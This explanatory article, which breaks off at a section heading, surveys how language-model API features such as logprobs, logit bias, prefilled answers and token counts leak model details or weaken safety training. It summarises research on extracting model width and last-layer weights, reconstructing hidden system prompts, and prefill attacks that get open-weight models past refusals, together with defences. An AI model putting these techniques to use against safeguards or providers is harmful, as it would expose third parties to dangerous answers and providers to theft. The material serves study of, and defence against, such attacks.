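# API features as side channels that weaken language model safety training

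## What a model API exposes and what safety training protects

An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive replies. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their language models through APIs. The customer's program sends text and gets text back, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's servers. Replies also contain fields other than the text, and requests can too. Providers added these fields to help developers control output formats, find faults and calculate bills. Researchers have shown that some of them reveal information about the model or weaken the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and providers have withdrawn or restricted several of them.

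### A request and its reply

*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, includes a small example with most of the fields in a request. A program asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the Latin name of the ant and offers three options. The request names the model and caps the reply at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that models process). The system prompt, which contains the application developer's instructions and goes before anything a user types, asks for only the letter of the correct option. The request also has a list of messages, each with a role. In this example, the list has one entry, the user's question.

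By default, the API keeps no memory between requests, so the caller's program sends the whole list of messages every time, including the model's earlier answers. Anthropic tells developers that they may write those answers themselves. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the equivalent interface, describes messages in the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model", though this presumption can be false. If the caller ends the list with an assistant message, which developers call a prefill, Claude models up to the 4.5 generation treat it as the start of their own answer and continue from there. Later Claude models return an error.

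Many requests also include sampling settings. The best known is temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of words is. The ant request has no sampling settings, and developers who move to Anthropic's newest models should leave them out, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, and any request for token probabilities, whenever the model reasons before it answers. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

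The reply to the ant question contains a thinking block, a text block with the letter C, a stop reason and two token counts. The thinking block represents the reasoning the model wrote before answering, but its text is blank and only a long encoded signature comes with it. The counts are 60 input tokens and 32 output tokens, which is more than one letter takes. Anthropic bills the hidden reasoning as output, so anyone can estimate from the output count roughly how long the model reasoned.

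The stop reason in this case means that the model finished on its own. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists six other values, including one for hitting the token cap and one for a refusal. The API returns a refusal as a successful response with an extra field that names the policy category behind it. OpenAI has a similar field for incomplete responses, whose possible values include a content filter.

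### How the answer comes out

Before the model runs, the server joins the system prompt and the messages into one long sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins. The model takes this sequence and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn, or the reply reaches the cap. If x is everything in the request and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

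P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Every factor depends on all the text to its left, whoever wrote that text. This is why a prefill works. The caller fixes the first few tokens of y, and the model computes the rest as if it had generated those tokens itself. When the model writes its own refusal, it generates it the same way it generates the letter C, as tokens that had a high probability after that particular request, though other continuations had some probability too.

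### Safety training and safety classifiers

Models first learn from very large collections of text. Safety training then uses example answers or ratings of answers to adjust the weights until the model becomes likely to refuse harmful requests and stays unlikely to refuse harmless ones.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested how much of a model's refusal behavior is stored in its weights. They used two pairs of open-weight models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had gone through safety training, and the researchers copied parts of that model into the other. In one pair, copying only the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, made the recipient refuse 19, 17 and 27 of 30 harmful prompts on three test sets. With only the attention layers copied, which carry information between positions, it refused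 5, 2 and 10. In the other pair, copying the MLP layers also led to more refusals than copying the attention layers, though the transfer was weaker on two of the three sets. Copying the MLP layers also made the first recipient overcautious, and it refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

These are small models of seven and eight billion parameters, and the test sets contained only harmful prompts that the trained model refused and the untrained one answered, so the counts are weak evidence about commercial systems. But when Zong and colleagues copied the weights, the refusals transferred too, without a separate set of rules. A customer who can change the weights through further training, or change the text that the next token depends on, can therefore also influence the refusals to some extent.

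A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them, whatever the main model would have written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of these built at Anthropic. Their "exchange classifier" reads the prompt, then reads the answer in batches while the main model is still producing it. In the final design, a linear probe screens all traffic using very little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. The probe is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations, so this test is not fully separate from the main model, though it doesn't change the activations it reads. When run alongside live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attack attempts, human testers found no single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions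 in the detail an unguarded model would give.

Safety training doesn't always come with classifiers, even within one product line. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 does not. Classifiers also tend to cover few subjects. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists one for biology and one for cybersecurity, so trained refusals are presumably almost the only protection against requests for help with harassment, for example. Where a classifier applies, it still screens answers that begin with a prefill, so experiments on a model without classifiers may overstate what a customer would get from a product that has them.

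### Side channels, leaks and control

In computer security, a side channel is a way a system leaks information other than through its intended output. In the classic example, from cryptography, Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that the time a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key, even when the encrypted output does not. The software he studied worked through the key piece by piece, and some pieces needed an extra multiplication. One timing reveals almost nothing, but over many timings, a correct guess about the next piece accounts for some of the variation, while a wrong guess adds to it. With 250 timings per trial, the correct guess came out ahead 88.5% of the time.

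Kocher also considered random delays as a defence but thought them weak, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. In his example, a hundredfold increase in noise raises the requirement from 1,000 timings to 10 million, which he still considered too few to be safe. He preferred to keep the attacker from knowing the number on which the key operates.

Response times fit this definition well, and so does the 32 in the ant example, a billing figure that happens to reveal the length of hidden reasoning. Log-probabilities, or logprobs, fit less well because the provider shares them deliberately. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. OpenAI offers it as a documented option, and Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a published interface specification, has a field for it. Logprobs are a side channel only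 when a caller can use them to work out something the provider did not mean to publish. Prefill is closer to tampering than to a side channel, because the caller writes in a place normally reserved for the model and nothing leaks.

The features fall into two groups according to what they do for the caller. Leak features give the caller more information about the model, and include logprobs, token counts, refusal categories and response times. Control features let the caller change how the model behaves, and include the system prompt, invented earlier messages, prefill, sampling settings and fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. Thinking blocks belong to both groups because the API returns them to the caller and the caller sends them back.

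### The attacker and the harm

The attacker here is an ordinary paying customer who can set every documented field, read everything the API returns, and repeat requests until stopped by a rate limit or account closure, but who has no access to weights or servers. Access to the API is easy to get. Anthropic requires no access approval for Claude Fable 5.2 on its own API, though it reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, for verified organizations. An API customer also has more power than a user of a finished chat application, because the customer writes the system prompt, and OpenAI ranks system and developer instructions above the user's. This threat model excludes attackers who steal the weights or intercept another customer's connection.

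People use "jailbreak" and "leak" loosely, which confuses three separate harms. A harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, endangers third parties. Disclosing model secrets mostly hurts the provider. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, might decline requests that push it to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic gives those refusals their own category. Disclosing other users' data hurts other customers, and preventing it depends mainly on how the servers keep accounts apart. Safety training mainly defends against harmful answers. Learning a hidden fact about a model's design does not make the model help anyone build a weapon, although some leaked information can make harmful answers easier to obtain.

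### Attack success rate

Studies of harmful answers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer under stated conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound because the conditions differ. The number of tries is the plainest case. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

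1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries, 40% in fifty and 98% in 392. The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival. Their method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues went on to test repetition without any special attack. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty answers to each unaltered request gave a success rate of 0.83. The best specialized attack had reached 0.88 on that model in another study, where answers were judged somewhat differently.

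The formula applies to one request at a time, so using it on an average rate can mislead. A one-try rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of success, or that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Repetition raises the rate to 98% in the first case but leaves it at 1% in the second. Since a paying customer can usually try again, the many-try rate is a better measure of the danger, unless the provider notices the repetition and intervenes.

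The judge matters too. This is usually another model, which decides whether each answer counts as harmful. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors raise one and lower the other. Some test requests are also hardly harmful. One set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and the team found that only one of its ten prompts about political activities asked for an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

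## Token probabilities and logit bias

Two API features give customers access to the step that converts a model's token scores into probabilities. Logprobs report some of the probabilities, and logit bias lets the caller raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before the conversion. Since 2023, researchers have used these features to measure the size of commercial models, copy one layer from two of them, and reconstruct hidden prompts given to open-weight models. OpenAI's most capable models and Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs.

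### From scores to probabilities

Engineers call the raw scores logits, and the softmax function converts them. If the vocabulary has V tokens and token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

The exponentials make every number positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a caller added a bias of +2 to token C.

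| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logit with bias | Probability with bias | Logprob with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 2 | 0.422 | −0.86 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 1 | 0.155 | −1.86 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 2 | 0.422 | −0.86 |

With the bias, C is as likely as A. A and B both lose probability even though their logits are unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by exp(b), so here C's odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, from roughly 1:10 to roughly 3:4. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on the models that support the setting. Since exp(100) is about 2.7 × 10^43, values near the ends of that range will in practice ban or force a token.

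Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so someone who sees the probabilities can work out how far apart the logits are but not their absolute values. Differences between logprobs equal the differences between the corresponding logits. In the table, A and B are exactly 1 apart in both, with or without the bias on C.

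Logprobs and logit bias both have ordinary uses. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Gemini model labels a lukewarm comment about a restaurant as neutral with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%. The labels "positive" and "negative" get less than 1% each. A program could send a comment to a human whenever the top two labels had similar probabilities. Dong also suggests using logprobs for autocomplete and for checking how well the documents supplied with a question support the answer. Logit bias helps developers get the model to choose from a fixed list of words.

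### Why the scores reveal a model's width

By the time a model computes its logits, it has condensed everything it has read into a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it produces the logits by multiplication:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden state, a list of d numbers, and z is the list of V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. V is much larger than d. The open-weight LLaMA models have a V of 32,000 and a d between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

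Since only d numbers can vary, the logits can reach only a small part of the space that V numbers could fill. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden state of a single number h. If W contains 2, 1 and 0, the logits are 2h, h and 0. With h = 1 these are the logits in the table, and with h = 3 they are 6, 3 and 0. The three logits lie on the same straight line for every prompt, so an observer who saw enough of them could tell that the model had a width of 1 without looking inside it. A width of 2 would spread the logits over a plane. In a real model they fill a space of d dimensions, so once an observer has d independent sets of logits, every later set is a weighted sum of those. Softmax doesn't hide this, because the logprobs preserve the differences between logits.

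Rounding introduces small errors, so researchers look for the point beyond which additional dimensions contribute almost nothing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this method on six open-weight models whose widths are public. Their estimates were within one of the official width for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of the official 768, and closer inspection showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

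The scores also contain most of the information in W itself. An outsider can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix G, because a model with the last layer WG and the hidden state G⁻¹h produces the same logits as one with W and h.

### One layer of a commercial model

Most of Carlini's team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, the team used logprobs and logit bias together to test five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024.

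| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Did the team copy the last layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Yes, for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Yes, for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | No (estimated cost $12) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | No (estimated cost $2,000) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | No (estimated cost $8,000) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI had already deprecated those models, and withheld the other two at the company's request. After they corrected for the unknown transformation, the layers they copied from ada and babbage differed from the real ones by no more than 0.0007 on average. They did not copy the layers of the other three models, in order to protect the weights, and they deleted their data after OpenAI checked the results.

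The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 2% of the weights, and nobody can generate text with it alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. They were surprised that outsiders could obtain any exact weights from a commercial model through its API, which they said had not been done before.

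Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of less than $1,000. They had to allow for identical requests sometimes returning different probabilities. The size of the dimensions dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they judged 4,096 the most likely width because designers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and faulty data can only push the estimate up.

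That reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. The researchers mention that a width of 4,608, which is 4,096 plus 512, would fit the measurement without any faulty data. The published record doesn't show which width is correct, because Carlini's team withheld the widths it had confirmed for two other versions of the model. Finlayson and colleagues also guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. This guess is even less certain because, as they point out, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, can have many more parameters at the same width.

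Carlini's team treated the leak as a vulnerability and warned every affected company it knew of before publishing, but Finlayson and colleagues saw no need to change the APIs. They thought a competitor would gain little from knowing a model's width while the training data, human feedback and engineering stayed secret, and that customers would be able to check which model they were paying for. The worst consequence they could find was that models would become cheaper to copy. For gpt-3.5-turbo, methods that need the probabilities of the whole vocabulary would cost about 25 times less.

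### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs after the disclosure. Carlini and colleagues say the companies did so in response to the attack, and that the changes either prevented it or made it more expensive. The team had members at both companies and was well placed to know, but this is the researchers' account, not a public explanation from either provider.

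Customers noticed OpenAI's change before they had an explanation for it. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported that since 3 March logit bias had no longer affected the logprobs in the reply, though it still influenced which tokens came out. In the example above, a caller who gave C a bias of +2 would now see it more often, but its logprob would still be −2.41. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to 4 March 2024 and added that the API now listed up to 20 likely tokens instead of five. OpenAI therefore seems to have given customers more logprobs while stopping logit bias from affecting them. In 2023, it had similarly stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeats the prompt in the reply.

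This did not close the leak completely. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that logit bias can reveal the relative scores even if the API returns no logprobs, although having both features made their attack about ten times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should not rely on that extra cost, because someone who already knows the space a model's scores occupy needs far fewer requests for each new set of scores. They thought removing logit bias would be an effective defence but would disappoint customers who use it. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the scores, which would make the model somewhat less useful.

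### Number formats and absolute scores

Later studies found leaks in the way computers store numbers. Models often calculate in formats with fewer bits to save memory and time, but these formats have wider gaps between the numbers they can represent. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format BF16 has 128 values, while the 32-bit format FP32 has more than 8 million. Logits in BF16 therefore fall on a coarse grid. Softmax shifts all the logprobs by the same amount, which makes the grid harder to see but doesn't change its spacing.

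*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) infers the numerical format of a model's logits from the 20 logprobs in a single reply. It concludes that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This gives a competitor only a hint about how OpenAI runs its newer models, because the rest of a model need not use the same format as its logits.

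Rounding can also leak information when the API returns no probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the effect of a bias, so customers could not detect it. Real computers round each sum, and the error depends on the size of the numbers. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this to recover absolute logits by setting biases and seeing only which token the model chose. They tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on three open-source serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), and on each they recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 test inputs. In a separate experiment they reconstructed the whole last layer of an even smaller model, with a 512-token vocabulary and a width of 64, again up to an unknown transformation.

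The main result assumes that the scores stay the same when a customer repeats a request and that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services may not meet the first condition. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the same one-letter prompt kept fluctuating over two weeks, because other customers' requests and differences between machines affect the calculation. Chen and Gong also tested a fix that subtracts the highest score from all the scores before adding the bias. In their experiments, this removed every difference they had observed between shifted sets of scores without changing which tokens the model chose. A provider that wants to keep logit bias could presumably adopt this fix without customers noticing.

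### Reconstructing hidden prompts

The text that affects each probability includes any system prompt, which an application's users normally cannot see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied how much information about that text remains in the probabilities for one next token. They first replaced a word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Later in the passage, the change hardly affected the most likely next tokens, but it still slightly changed the probabilities of unlikely ones.

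The researchers then trained a separate model to work backwards from the probabilities to the prompt. On prompts like those in its training data, it recovered 27% exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. The researchers also tried 20 written requests asking the model to repeat its prompt. None got an exact copy from the chat model, but on the base model, which has no chat training, the best request recovered 37%, more than the trained method. The trained method did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. From the chat model, it recovered 8% of a set of programming prompts and 7% of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The setup limited sequences to 64 tokens, and many system prompts are far longer.

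*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with the low-dimension argument. If the scores for 100,000 tokens depend on a few thousand hidden values, then a few thousand probabilities contain nearly all the information in the full set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimated that about 4,600 probabilities would be enough in place of 100,277. Needing fewer probabilities per token let them follow the probabilities over many tokens of an answer instead of one, which helps because some parts of a prompt clearly affect the probabilities only later in the answer. In one example, the word "afraid" in the hidden prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear".

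On Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 23% to 51% for general instructions and from 17% to 60% for programming prompts. The 17% came from an earlier method that reads only the text of the answers; the best earlier method based on probabilities had recovered 8% on those prompts. Withdrawing logprobs would therefore make reconstruction harder but would not prevent it.

System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary ones. On a scale where 100 means all the tokens match, regardless of order, the new method scored 89 for general instructions but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. Additional training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues think the likely cause of the difficulty is that chat training discourages models from repeating their system prompts. The method also recovered fewer prompts from Llama 3 Instruct,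 a newer model with more of this training. It recovered 33% of general instructions and 22% of programming ones.

The method also transfers poorly between models. When the researchers trained it on Llama 2 7B and applied it to Mistral 7B, it scored 38 on general instructions, while the text-only method scored 61. An attacker would probably have to collect many prompts and probabilities from a commercial model to do well against it. Nazir and colleagues still advise companies not to rely on cost or chat training to protect sensitive prompts. Finlayson and colleagues were less worried about this use, since developers already know that system prompts leak and that they should keep private information out of them.

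### Secrecy and safety training

These results all concern secrecy, and none of the researchers used them to obtain a harmful answer. They matter for safety training because token probabilities can show how close a model is to complying with a harmful request.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's design. Carlini and colleagues explain the safety reason by saying that models are easier to attack when more information is available. This is reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't establish how much a particular fact would help an attacker. They suggested that a copy of the last layer might improve other attacks, but left the question to future work. For now, the reasons for keeping a model's width or number format secret are mostly commercial, and safety is more relevant to restricting the probabilities themselves.

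### The withdrawal of logprobs

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, on 16 July 2025. Customers could see the probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. The paper by Carlini and colleagues had come out more than a year earlier, so Google presumably knew about the leak and thought the feature was worth offering in this form.

Google did not carry logprobs over to its next generation of models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no logprobs, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and asked whether this was a bug or deliberate. In August 2026 a Google staff member replied that the models were working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The staff member gave no reason and did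 not answer a question about whether the feature would come back.

OpenAI withdrew logprobs more gradually. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* recalled that the company's reasoning models had not returned them since the first, o1-preview. Some later models let developers turn reasoning off, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that way. In one user's tests, however, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative per token. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, and it was hard to tell from outside OpenAI whether the errors came from a fault or a policy.

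The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists logprobs among the features that GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, does not support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove them for both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November. Three smaller or older models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, can still run without reasoning, and they apparently still return logprobs in that mode under OpenAI's rule for the GPT-6 family.

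OpenAI gave no reason in any of these documents. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that most providers held back probabilities for the whole vocabulary because the full set is large and expensive to send, or to prevent distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) and protect company secrets. Their suggestion predates the withdrawals of 2026, but the same motives could apply to a shorter list of probabilities.

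The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI abandoned the feature for security reasons. Its first response to the 2024 attack was apparently to return more alternatives, with the bias left out, which is an odd step for a company about to drop the feature on those grounds. The same entry also rules out custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have been simplifying the settings for reasoning models, but Carlini and colleagues had warned that temperature might leak scores too, so a security motive is just as plausible.

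Logprobs are easier to get outside the newest OpenAI and Google models. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included every available xAI model, the GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. The researchers wanted logprobs to detect when a provider changes a model without telling its customers. There is little reason to hide logprobs for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and compute every probability, though a company that runs one behind its own application may still have a system prompt to protect.

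## Answers that begin with the caller's words

Logit bias makes chosen tokens more or less likely, while prefilling lets the caller write the first tokens of the answer and has the model continue from there. Developers used prefilling mostly to control formatting, but researchers have found that it also gets many models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Anthropic once recommended prefilling but removed it from new models in February 2026.

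### What developers used it for

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for older Claude models, recommended prefilling to skip introductory remarks, to get output in formats such as JSON or XML, and to keep a character consistent in role play. A program that needed JSON could supply the opening brace. In the text that models learn from, a preamble rarely follows a brace, so the model would continue with the data.

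Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions other common uses of prefills, including resuming an interrupted answer, repeating reminders in long conversations, and steering around unnecessary refusals. So some ordinary customers were already using prefills to override the model's judgment about what to refuse, and the same openings may also get a model past refusals that are justified.

### Why a fixed opening matters

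Without a prefill, the probability of an answer to a request x is a product with one factor for each token, from P(y₁ | x) to P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1). If the caller fixes the first k tokens as c₁ to c_k, the first k factors drop out. The model's probabilities matter only from the next token onwards:

P(y_k+1, …, y_T | x, c₁, …, c_k) = P(y_k+1 | x, c₁, …, c_k) × … × P(y_T | x, c₁, …, c_k, y_k+1, …, y_T−1)

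Suppose a model always begins its answer to a harmful request with either R, a token that opens a refusal, or C, a token that opens a compliant answer. It picks R 99% of the time and never gives a harmful answer after R. After C, it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and refuses otherwise. The table compares this model with a second one that is just as likely to start with C but much more likely to refuse after it.

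| Model | Chance of starting with C | Chance of harm after C | Harmful answers without a prefill | Harmful answers when the caller fixes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mainly at the first token | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Also turns back later | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |

Both models would look fairly safe in a test that sent each request once, without a prefill. The large difference between them is in a factor that such a test rarely measures.

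*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme version of this example. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0, but the rest has probability 1 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has probability 0, even though training has done nothing to suppress the harmful part.

### Where safety training changes a model

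Qi and colleagues argue that real safety training comes uncomfortably close to this. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the safety-trained versions, using 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each, which they had generated with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in these answers, they gave both versions the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

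D = Σ P_trained(v) × ln(P_trained(v) / P_base(v))

D is zero if the two versions give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. In the toy example, suppose the base version starts with C 80% of the time and then continues to a harmful answer 95% of the time. D is about 1.54 for the choice between R and C. It is only 0.02 for the choice between continuing and turning back, where training has lowered the probability of continuing only from 95% to 90%.

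The real models showed the same pattern. The divergence between the trained model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so the two behaved much alike once a harmful answer was under way.

In a second experiment, the researchers prefilled the base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective of five such openings, the share of requests that led to harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models are trained on text that includes many refusals, so they can continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training therefore needs to change only the first few tokens of an answer to make a model look safe. The safety-trained models did begin their refusals with a few stock phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with one of two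 phrases.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally begin with instructions for a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself. Once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces a bad opening, so this training also has few chances to correct what comes after one.

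### Training on answers that recover

The obvious remedy is to add the missing training examples, in which the model refuses after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately in half the training cases, and to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. The researchers also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to limit changes to its other behavior.

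Before this training, Llama 2 7B Chat completed 42% to 57% of the harmful answers, depending on how many opening tokens the researchers supplied, from 5 to 40. Afterwards, it completed 3% to 5%. Its divergence from the base model also increased at later token positions, as expected from the explanation. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that appends an optimized string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, although the training was not designed to counter that attack.

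The model's general helpfulness fell slightly on AlpacaEval, where a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That test would probably miss the most likely side effect, which is that the model breaks off harmless answers on sensitive subjects. The robustness test was also fairly easy, since the openings were pieces of harmful answers like those in training and were shorter than the longest the model had practised on. Someone who knew about the training could look for an opening it did not cover. Still, the result is good evidence for the explanation, because changing the later tokens changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite approach for fine-tuning, and found that protecting the first few tokens helped the model keep refusing afterwards.

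### Fifty models and 115 tries

Newer open-weight models still have this problem. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 such models on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each, for a total of 115 tries per request. A try counted as a success only if two other models both judged that the answer gave substantial help.

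Since repetition alone can raise a success rate, the researchers also sent every request 115 times without a prefill for comparison.

Struppek and colleagues report two attack success rates. The best-single rate uses only the kind of opening that worked on the most requests, and is the share of requests for which at least one of its five versions worked. Among six large recent models, this rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was much more resistant, at about 32%. The any-of-many rate is the share of requests for which any of the 115 tries worked. It was close to 100% for nearly all the models, and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

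Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling can have raised that share by at most 17 points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused much more consistently without a prefill, so their results are better evidence of prefilling's effect.

The any-of-many rate is an upper figure for these 23 kinds of opening because the best one for each request is chosen after all the results are known. An attacker might need as many as 115 tries and would then have to recognize the useful answer, which is hard for someone who needs the model's help. The judges' mistakes also accumulate. If they wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and these errors were independent, 115 tries would produce a false success for about 69% of requests. The real error rate for plain refusals must have been below 1%, since some models had low success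 rates without prefills, but answers that sound compliant and contain nothing useful are probably harder to judge. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

An attacker could exceed the combined success rate of the 115 general-purpose tries. Openings written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55% of requests, and a variation reached 84%, above that combined rate. The best-single rate overstates what an attacker could expect without knowing which kind of opening suits a model. Averaged over the six models, the best kind succeeded on 74% of requests and at least one other on less than 20%.

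Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, the any-of-many rate was similar at every size, and in one Qwen3 family the larger models did worse. Struppek and colleagues think training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

### The same words on either side of a marker

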